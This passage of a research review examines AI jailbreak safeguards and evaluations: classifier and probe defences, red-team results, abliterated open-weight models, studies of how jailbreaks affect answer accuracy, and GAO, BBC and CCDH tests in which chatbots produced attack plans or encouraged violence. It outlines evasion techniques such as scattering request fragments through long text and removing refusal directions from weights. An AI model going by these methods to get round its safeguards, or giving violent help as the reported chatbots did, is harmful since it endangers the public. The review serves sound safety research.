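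The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical to release. Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The attack success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, although the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation than running it without them.

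In the February 2025 challenge, people tried to get past classifiers of this kind and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Besides the one universal jailbreak, they found another that Anthropic considered borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and for parts of the answer to the last question. The four people who got through every level shared $55,000.

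The participants had an advantage over a real attacker because they learned straight away from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone with harmful aims would have to find out by following the instructions. But the grader was also a Claude model, and it refused to grade about 1% of the submissions.

Blocking some answers may be useful even when others get through. In the earlier contest, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports. If a project needed ten such answers, each with an independent 60% chance of success, an attacker would get all ten about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Anthropic's researchers present a similar model, which also gives some credit for partial answers, only as an illustration. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker might fill a gap from a textbook. Still, the calculation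 shows why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which would raise the chance of success for every step at once.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through a long harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question. Both kinds of attack tended to make the model's answers less accurate, but some attacks reduced accuracy much less than others.

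As a remedy, Cunningham and colleagues chose a classifier that reads the question and answer together, which increased the classifiers' computation by half. They then reduced the computation with a linear probe, which reuses the activations the main model has already produced. For one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, they calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

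In the finished system, the probe screens exchanges first and sends about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier. The system then blocks or allows the answer based on a weighted average of the two scores. The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

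| Version | Classifier computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

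The evidence is much stronger for lower cost than for better protection. At the rate in the top row, 198,000 queries would turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The teams also faced different questions and bounties from the third version onwards, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the finished system needs about 1% more computation and emphasises that no red-teamer had found a universal jailbreak after more than 1,700 hours. The paper itself reports that nobody in the bounty programme found one for the third version in the table either, but a footnote adds that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort. Whether a bounty turns up a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who takes part and how much they stand to gain.

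### Hours to a universal jailbreak

Outside tests are valuable because a company has an interest in its own safeguards looking strong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes the best-known series of such tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since late 2023, and its red team has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested.

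The institute compared how long it took to jailbreak two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. For the earlier model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a roughly 40-fold improvement. That is correct for these two models, but they are weak evidence about safeguards in general, because biological misuse is among the subjects companies defend most heavily. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content in *State of Jailbreaks*.

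Safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. It concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

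Later results are mixed. The UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that automated attacks had beaten deployed classifiers. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. That is far longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for subjects other than biology. Strong safeguards may be spreading to other fields, but this result covers only one model.

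Once an expert has spent hours finding a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it in minutes until the developer notices and blocks it. How quickly the developer does this may matter as much as how long the jailbreak took to find.

### Differences between developers

By 2026, leading models differed widely in how well they resisted jailbreaking. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300.

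A month earlier, in June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) had reported a jailbreak of one of the two winners. Both reports can be right, because a jailbreak that works on a few questions is much easier to find than a universal one, and a developer can block a known attack within weeks.

Newer models show a similar but narrower spread. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt to jailbreak a model succeeds. In its November 2026 reports, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and the chance for biological weapons was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on Astra and 12 on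 Neon. These numbers of tries are low enough that the companies also need to monitor accounts.

Rankings like these can also change with a setting users never see. Cisco found that attacks over several messages had a success rate almost 45 percentage points lower against Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before replying, was on.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already run, so developers with weaker safeguards could catch up without inventing anything. Until they adopt something like it, an attacker who fails on one chatbot can move to another, unless only the best-defended models are capable enough to help.

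### Models that anyone can alter

None of these defences can be enforced on an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it, because the user can run it without the classifiers and there is no account to ban. The developer also can't fix weaknesses in copies people already have. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Many users don't need a jailbreak because they can use models whose refusals others have already removed. The usual method, "abliteration", builds on the research into refusal directions and alters a model's weights to suppress refusal. It used to require an expert, but by May 2026, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, free software could do it in minutes. The head of one AI security company said a $400 laptop was enough. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models,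 listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. It is hard to establish how many people use these models, or for what, because the models run privately and work offline.

People have legitimate reasons to want models whose refusals have been removed. Security researchers use them, and police could use them to simulate an attack. The developer of one abliteration tool told NPR that a handful of companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may ask. A company probably can't enforce a refusal on a computer it doesn't control.

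Filtering the training data is more promising. The UK institute cites early evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning a dangerous capability while leaving harmless ones intact, but it is unclear how precisely this works in practice. Hosting sites can also restrict access to models that someone has altered for harmful purposes, which makes them harder to find but doesn't remove copies already in circulation.

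The further open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the less they undermine the closed models' safeguards. In its 2025 report, the UK institute put the gap at between four and eight months, depending on the test. Strong safeguards on the most capable models therefore delay wide access to a dangerous capability more than they prevent it. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies can prepare for misuse before the capability becomes easy to obtain without safeguards.

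## Tests of whether jailbroken answers are any good

Getting past a refusal is of little use to an attacker if the answer is wrong. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to reproduce a jailbreak whose inventors had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4. The inventors had printed the beginning of a reply that looked like bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues ran the jailbreak themselves, read the full replies, and found most of them vacuous or incoherent, with nothing anyone could use.

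A model gives a useful answer only if it is both willing and able to, and many tests had measured only willingness. Souly and colleagues therefore built a grader that scores both:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the ratings for specificity and convincingness each range from 0 to 1. The team paid five people to rate 1,361 replies for comparison. The grader's scores averaged 0.01 higher than the human ones, while scores based on a search for stock refusal phrases averaged 0.48 higher.

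A specific and convincing answer can still be false. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) points out that jailbroken models hallucinate in the same ways as other models, so a reply may contradict the request, itself or the facts. Factual errors are the hardest to catch because the grader has to know the subject. Newer graders don't solve this. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) strips the padding from a reply before judging it, and its verdicts matched human labels on 97% of 330 replies that contained no refusal. But those labels recorded whether a reply was complete, clear and on topic, not whether it would work.

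### Harmless questions with known answers

*The Jailbreak Tax* gives two reasons why grading bomb recipes is so difficult. Few people have the expertise to tell a good design from a bad one. And even an expert who found a mistake couldn't say whether the jailbreak had caused it, without knowing how well the same model would have answered if it had never learned to refuse. (Nobody can responsibly check a recipe by following it, either.)

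Researchers can measure how jailbreaks affect the quality of answers by applying them to harmless questions with known answers. Souly and colleagues used 37 jailbreak methods to alter 171 questions from a general-knowledge exam. GPT-4o would answer these questions without a jailbreak, so any fall in its score had to come from the jailbreak. They also tried the methods on prohibited questions with Dolphin, an open-weight model trained not to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to make answers worse.

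*The Jailbreak Tax* went further by making models refuse harmless questions, so that the jailbreaks had something to overcome. It used 1,000 school mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and some harder competition mathematics. The researchers instructed some models not to answer questions on the subject and trained others on examples of refusals. After this training, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters declined about 95% of the school problems.

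For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the refusals Anthropic had already trained into it. They reworded the mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug smuggling without changing the calculations, and the model refused 93% of them. Strange wording alone might confuse a model, so the researchers also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model got right in that form.

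They then measured the jailbreak tax, the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when it answers under a jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy.

Jailbroken accuracy here covers only the questions the model answered, so a refusal doesn't count as a mistake. A tax of zero means the attacker gets answers as accurate as anyone else's.

The eight jailbreaks in the study differed widely in how much they reduced accuracy. The largest loss was 92%, in mathematics, which would take a model that normally gets 94% of problems right down to about 8%. Some attacks caused almost no loss, and a jailbreak's success at getting answers did not clearly predict how good those answers would be. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only model tested with its developer's own refusals, the largest loss was 26%.

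In one of the study's examples, a problem about a smuggler's pay rises, the right answer was 20 kilograms. The jailbroken model wrote a detailed solution but misapplied some of the rises and got 7. A grader checking only for cooperation or detail would have counted this as a success.

Refusal training didn't cause the drop in accuracy, because the model's accuracy returned to normal when the researchers directly reversed the instruction to refuse. They also found that larger versions of Llama 3.1 did no better under jailbreaks than smaller ones, and that jailbreaks didn't consistently reduce accuracy more on harder problems. If that were true of all models, defenders could expect jailbreaks to keep reducing the accuracy of answers as models improved.

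### Reassurance from bad answers

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its new safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were adequate, citing as part of its evidence that successful jailbreaks "can substantially degrade model capabilities".

Its figures came from the February 2025 challenge, where Anthropic again scored answers against a checklist of details from an unguarded model. The average scores for the eight questions add up to 38.7 points for jailbroken answers that passed, 31% below the unguarded model's 56.0. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher.

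That gap probably overstates how much the jailbreaks degraded the model's answers. Participants moved on to the next question as soon as they had a passing answer, as Anthropic acknowledges, so they weren't trying to match the unguarded model. The scores don't show how much of the gap came from the jailbreaks and how much from participants stopping early.

### The same test on stronger models

A year later, Anthropic researchers tested the idea much more thoroughly. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 28 jailbreaks to test five of the company's Claude models on five sets of harmless science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. The models ranged in strength from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The team also tested Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort, which let it reason at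 length before answering.

The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, first normally and then on average across the 28 jailbreaks.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, normal | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
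| Virology | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Gene cloning | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. These are relative losses, and they are easy to confuse with losses in percentage points. On the biosecurity questions, Haiku's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 55.1%. That is a loss of 27.1 percentage points, and because 27.1 is 33% of 82.2, it is also a relative loss of 33%. In virology, where Haiku's normal score was much lower, a similar relative loss of 32% came to only 15.2 points. Averaged over all five sets, the losses were 20.4 points for Haiku and 7.1 for Opus. (The paper prints these with per cent signs as well, which doesn't help.)

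Two-thirds of the points Opus lost were on gene cloning. Across the other four sets its relative loss averaged only 3.5%.

The gene-cloning result also shows that the tax can be a poor guide to danger, because it can rise even as the attacker gets better answers. Without the extra thinking, Opus 4.6 scored 75.8% normally and 62.7% when jailbroken, a tax of 17%. Maximum thinking raised the scores to 97.0% and 73.2%, but the normal score rose more, so the tax increased to 25%.

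An attacker cares about how good the answers are. Jailbreaking made Opus 4.6, the strongest model, slightly less accurate, but it still beat Sonnet 4.5 on every set of questions. Sonnet 4.5 is a mid-range Claude model from the previous year, and it was tested without a jailbreak. An attacker could therefore get better answers from the jailbroken model than an ordinary user would get from a slightly older one.

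Small differences in accuracy also build up over a long project. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers, and each is independently as likely to be right as an answer to one of the biosecurity questions. A jailbreak would cut Haiku's chance of getting all ten right from 14% to 0.3%, but Opus's only from 34% to 27%.

### Why stronger models lose less

Many of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the wording of a request, so the model has to work out what the question is before it can answer. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models and found that success at reading the disguised question correlated strongly with answering it correctly (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Haiku often failed to read the question, as GPT-3.5 Turbo had in Wei and colleagues' tests. As models improve, then, they become able to understand disguised requests and lose little accuracy when answering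 them.

The 2025 study found no such benefit from a bigger model, possibly in part because of the attacks it used. Some of them had a second model rewrite the question, which can remove details, such as a number, that the target model needs and can't recover however capable it is. The later study's jailbreaks are fixed transformations that preserve the question's content.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that needed recall. To measure how much reasoning each set required, Zhu and colleagues compared the models' normal scores with and without a chance to reason first. Reasoning added about 1 percentage point on biosecurity knowledge and 25 on graduate-level science. Averaged across the models, jailbreaks lowered accuracy relative to normal by 12.0% on the biosecurity questions and 21.8% on the science questions.

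One possible explanation is that handling a complicated jailbreak causes a model to make more small errors, which accumulate over a chain of reasoning. The researchers didn't test this, and they call the pattern suggestive because they had only five sets of questions. The loss was larger still, at 40%, in a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as an agent.

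### Limits of the 2026 study

All five sets of questions were multiple-choice, so guessing can inflate a struggling model's scores. Guessing alone would get about a quarter of the four-option biosecurity questions right. Subtracting those 25 points from both of Haiku's scores raises its relative loss on that set from 33% to 47%. The same correction raises Opus's loss only from about 2% to 3%, so guessing can't explain why the stronger model did so well.

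Recognising a correct answer is also easier than producing one. In some of the tests, the model received the answer options in plain text after working on a disguised question, but an attacker asking for a procedure has no options to give it. Huang and colleagues object more generally that mathematics and biology questions may not represent real malicious requests. Zhu and colleagues chose subjects close to those that worry developers, but they acknowledge assuming that the losses would be similar on harmful questions.

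The team tried ten ways of prompting for each combination of jailbreak, model and question set, such as asking the model to criticise its own answer, and reported only the best result. They did the same for the normal scores, so the comparison is fair, but a real attacker wouldn't have the answer key needed to identify the best method. No method was best more than about 20% of the time, and using a single one throughout would have lowered scores by several percentage points on most jailbreaks.

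Averaging over 28 jailbreaks could mislead in the other direction, since an attacker would choose one that works well. But most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The study looked at one attack for a trade-off between getting past the classifiers and giving accurate answers, and didn't find one.

Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models. They expect other companies' models to follow the same trend, but these results don't show whether they do. Anthropic's involvement is less of a worry than usual, because the findings undercut a reassurance the company had given a year earlier.

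### Counting on wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop assuming a jailbreak will make answers meaningfully worse, unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. That seems right despite the study's limits. The 2025 results already showed that some jailbreaks barely reduce answer quality, and attackers can choose those. The newer results suggest that answer quality also falls least in the strongest models, whose help would be most dangerous.

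*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that the risk from its model stays below a chosen level. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that gets the same responses as unrestricted access would. When red-teamers attack the model, the developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This method doesn't need to assume that jailbreaking makes answers worse, because the developer would get credit for worse answers only when its testers had received them.

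The protection that wrong answers give also depends on who reads them. Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks gives a lower score to a technique that produces both good and bad outputs if only an expert can tell them apart. Novices need the most help and are the least able to spot mistakes. Even a novice can often test software by running it, but an error in a biological procedure may not show up until someone tries it in a laboratory.

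## Investigators who asked public chatbots for dangerous help

In 2026 auditors, journalists and campaigners used public chatbots as ordinary users would, to see whether the chatbots would give someone a workable plan for an attack even with their filters and account monitoring running. Tests on harmless questions can't show this. Some of the investigators then asked specialists, including people who had worked in bomb disposal, whether the answers would work.

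### The GAO tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office, ran its tests at the request of Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in November, auditors tested the four most used chatbots as of that April: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After consulting experts, they chose two scenarios, a home-made bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and didn't tell the developers.

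The testers met some resistance with all four chatbots, in the form of refused requests, disappearing information, or an account suspended by the company. They used common techniques to get past these safeguards every time, and each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience.

In these tests, the companies could suspend accounts, a safeguard that public jailbreaking contests usually leave out. That makes the result more worrying than a similar one from a contest. But GAO's staff had little to fear from a suspension, while someone planning a real attack might worry that the company would call the police.

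To judge whether the plans were viable, GAO worked out with experts which parts it could safely check, then checked them through research, surveillance and interviews. It consulted a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, among others, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

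This is good evidence that the plans were more than the confident nonsense that some jailbreaks produce. GAO concluded that its staff "could have caused grave harm" if they had been malicious and carried out the plans. But besides having the plans, they would have had to obtain the materials, do the practical work without a serious mistake and avoid attention throughout, and GAO attempted none of this.

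GAO also withheld its prompts, the technical details and the name of the chatbot behind each plan. Publishing them would have been reckless, but without them outsiders can't check how much of each plan came from the chatbot and how much the testers supplied in their questions.

### One run per chatbot

GAO ran the experiment once with each chatbot. A single success proves that a chatbot can give this kind of help, but reveals little about how often it would. If only 5% of testers could get a plan from a chatbot, a single test could still succeed. Four successes in four tests are stronger evidence that the problem is common, but if each test had a 47% chance of success, all four would still succeed about 5% of the time.

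The results can't be used to rank the chatbots either, because each was tested on only one of the two scenarios. FedScoop reports that Anthropic objected to the comparison between models in a written reply, and that objection seems right. It doesn't affect the main finding, which doesn't depend on a ranking.

Anthropic also told GAO that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. All four companies pointed to their existing policies and said their products had improved since the spring. They generally accepted that models make mistakes or that the technology can't prevent every misuse.

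GAO sent one company's chatbot more than 300 prompts. Company representatives told the auditors that about a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh thought this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but his team had still got the information it wanted.

Both descriptions could be accurate. The fractions are rough, and three harmful answers among 300 would be an attack success rate of only 1%, which would look like a good result for the model in most of the published tests. But three answers might be all that someone needed. Individually harmless answers could also have added up to a harmful plan, in which case a count of harmful answers would be zero.

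Walsh's explanation was that the products try to be helpful and can't yet tell why someone is asking. That is a large part of the difficulty, but a chatbot doesn't need to know a user's motives to refuse a request that is dangerous no matter who makes it.

### The bomb the BBC had built

The BBC checked the chatbots' output more thoroughly than GAO did. In April 2026, it used publicly available techniques to obtain detailed bomb-making instructions from versions of Grok and Gemini, according to Faisal's *BBC Investigation* (2026). A licensed explosives specialist then used the instructions to build a device and detonated it at a controlled site. *BBC safety probe finds AI chatbots give bomb-making instructions* (2026) reports that Gareth Collett, a brigadier who once led the British army's bomb disposal work, called the instructions credible for a viable device.

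Somebody followed these instructions and the device exploded, whereas graders of jailbroken answers usually have to estimate whether instructions would work.

The specialist's skill makes the result harder to interpret, though. Someone who builds explosive devices for a living has tacit knowledge that a beginner lacks, such as how to handle the materials, recognise a step that looks wrong and fill a gap almost without noticing. A licensed specialist can also get the materials legally. The test therefore shows that the instructions were good enough for an expert, who presumably could have managed without them.

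A beginner might have failed with the same instructions or been injured, but nobody could ethically test this. It would be safer to have the specialist follow the text literally, stopping to record each point that required outside knowledge. A longer record would suggest that the result depended more on the specialist's knowledge and that a less skilled person would be less likely to succeed with the instructions.

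Accounts differ on who prompted the chatbots. Reporteri's *AI Chatbots Gave BBC Bomb-Making Instructions* (2026) describes the BBC as getting past the safeguards itself and hiring specialists to test the plans. According to Vázquez's *La BBC logra que dos asistentes de IA le den instrucciones correctas* (2026), a Spanish report from the news agency EFE, the BBC hired specialists to question the chatbots, and they succeeded without great difficulty. An ordinary user would need less skill to do the same if the journalists managed it alone than if they needed specialists. Either way, the techniques were already public, though the BBC has not said which ones it used.

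### Fixed, then bypassed again

When the BBC tried the same techniques four months later, most of the models it tested refused. This gives some independent support to the companies' assurances that their products had improved since the spring.

The improvement may have been narrow, since developers find it much easier to block a technique they have seen than a new variation on it. In October FAR.AI, the safety organisation that had ranked developers' defences in July, tried similar public techniques and got past the safeguards again. Faisal reports that many models, again including versions of Grok and Gemini, gave its researchers detailed information on making a bomb.

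Google told the BBC that the model in the original test was no longer available and that its latest updates block known jailbreaking methods. FAR.AI's result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Google may have made those updates after October and its claim doesn't cover methods that are even slightly new. But the result does mean that the August refusals were weak evidence of lasting protection. The company behind Grok didn't respond to the BBC.

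The subject of the requests probably matters too. Companies have built their strongest classifiers for biological, chemical and similar weapons, so their defenses may be weaker against requests about conventional bombs. That would help explain how GAO got plans from all four chatbots in the spring, while FAR.AI found in July that models from two of the same four companies were expensive to jailbreak for chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The two groups also tested at different times, and a single attack plan is easier to obtain than a jailbreak that works reliably across a field.

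### Chatbots and supposed 13-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots under conditions closer to ordinary use than those of GAO and the BBC, which had set out to defeat safeguards. Between November and December 2025, researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and acted out 18 scenarios in which the user was planning violence, including shootings and bombings.

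Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight chatbots were willing to help. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

The researchers collected more than 700 responses, using accounts in the United States and Ireland. If they spread these evenly, each chatbot gave about 70, or roughly four per scenario. That is plenty to distinguish a chatbot that nearly always helped from one that usually refused, but too few to rank chatbots whose scores were a few percentage points apart, particularly since answers to the same scenario are likely to be similar.

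Willingness to help is also a lower standard than the one GAO and the BBC used. A response can assist someone who has announced a violent plan without containing anything difficult to find, and eight chatbots' willingness doesn't establish that any of them produced a plan an expert would call viable. The responses are troubling because the chatbots gave them after the user had revealed a violent intent, even if the information was easy to find.

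Claude mostly refused the supposed teenagers in the first investigation, but a few months later GAO's testers got an attack plan out of it. A model that refuses ordinary requests can still produce dangerous material for a determined user. Those refusals are still useful, because many people who ask a chatbot about violence won't know any bypass techniques, and some may give up or reconsider after a refusal.

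In the tests with teenage accounts, Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, also encouraged violence without prompting in seven cases, or about one in ten if it gave about 70 of the responses. This danger does not depend on the quality of a chatbot's instructions.

### Biologists' transcripts

In April 2026 the New York Times reported on conversations in which biosecurity experts had tested public chatbots. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, described the chatbots' suggestions as strikingly detailed and said they covered several stages of a biological attack. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has tested AI systems for years, told the newspaper that some chatbots had combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. SFist (2026) reported that other researchers confirmed this.

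Experts are the right people to judge such answers, but when they also ask the questions, the results can overstate how much a chatbot would help a beginner. An expert knows what to ask next and when to press for more, and a well-chosen question already contains part of the answer. A beginner might get a vaguer reply from the same chatbot and not notice what was missing. Transcripts from beginners, graded by experts who didn't know who had written the questions, would better show how much chatbots help the people who most need it.

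Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. They acknowledged that risks remained and said they were strengthening their safeguards. It is plausible that the information was public, but it doesn't follow that the answers did not enable harm, because a chatbot can make public information more useful by selecting and organising it.

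NBC News asked one of OpenAI's open-weight models questions about biological weapons, and Stef Batalis, a biotechnology expert at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of the answers. She found that the individual steps were correct, but the model had assembled them from different sources and they would not have worked as a complete set of instructions. A grader who checked each step separately could have given those answers full marks.

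That finding covers only ten answers from one model, and stronger models have appeared since. It still shows why the BBC's device can't settle the question for biology. In both fields a plan has to work as a whole, but a biological project also requires difficult laboratory work. GNET notes that UN and EU research still finds significant hurdles for non-state groups trying to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

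The British radio station LBC got a similar assessment when it investigated what Grok would reveal about chemical and biological weapons. James Milnes, who used to work on defence against such weapons for the Ministry of Defence and NATO, said most of the underlying knowledge had been available for years. He said AI might help people learn faster but "does not replace real capability", and he thought the main obstacles were still a lack of motive, materials and hands-on skill.

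LBC also tried other chatbots and reports that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot withheld the details. Journalists and campaigners have more reason to publish a chatbot's failures than its refusals, so a collection of press investigations will tend to make safeguards look weaker than they are. GAO avoided some of this problem by choosing the four most used chatbots before anyone knew the results.

### Hours instead of weeks

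GAO and the companies agree on more than is apparent from their public statements. GAO states that the information in the four plans "wasn't new". It is concerned about how quickly the chatbots turned that information into viable plans, which took hours "rather than weeks or months".

If that is right, the chatbots helped a great deal. Someone who would have lost interest after two weeks of confusing research might finish a plan in a day. A shorter planning period would also give friends, relatives and the police less time to notice.

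But GAO timed its testers only with chatbots and had no internet-only control, so the figure of weeks or months is an estimate of how long the work would have taken without them. The chatbots saved most of the work if a comparable web-only team would have needed three weeks, but very little if it would have finished in 15 hours.

The other investigations also lacked a comparison without a chatbot. The BBC's specialist didn't build a second device from instructions found through a search engine, and CCDH's testers, who posed as teenagers, didn't try to plan the same attacks with web searches alone. These tests can show that public products provide dangerous help and, where specialists checked it, that some of it is sound, but they can't measure uplift.

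The missing comparison matters because the web had already made this kind of information much easier to get before chatbots existed. Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, told LBC that a terrorist once had to meet someone and earn their trust to obtain it, but can now find it online immediately and anonymously, without that risk. He said terrorist manuals are not new, but he wouldn't underestimate the effect of such easy access.

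A sound comparison would also have to account for the testers' skill. GAO's staff knew how to get past safeguards, and people who can do that may be unusually good at finding things online. Hassan summarised the results by saying that a terrorist could log on and leave with a "concrete playbook" in under 12 hours. That is true of a terrorist as capable and persistent as GAO's auditors, but the tests don't show how long a less skilled person would take, or whether that person would recognise a bad plan from the chatbot.

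## Controlled trials of people with and without AI

Controlled trials include a comparison group that uses only the internet, which GAO and the BBC lacked. Nearly all published trials concern biology. One exception is RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which gave 157 people cybersecurity challenges. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the trials described here had people plan or build a conventional bomb.

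### Planning studies in 2024

In the early trials, people planned an attack on paper. RAND, a US research institute, randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to a summary by Gupta and colleagues, the plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time). The models dated from the summer of 2023, and their refusals hindered the teams.

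OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models much weaker than today's.

### Biology problems at a computer

By mid-2025, models made a large difference to written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight biology tests to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some problems were multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. Others required programming, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Everyone could search the web, and in the model condition they could also use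 several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, an increase of about three and a half times. The reported figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, though the headline result presents it as how many times as accurate novices were with models. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, and the two ends of the interval give about 12% and 27%. Even 12% would be a substantial gain, although the assisted novices still got more than four in five problems wrong.

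Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% with the web alone and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better than they were.

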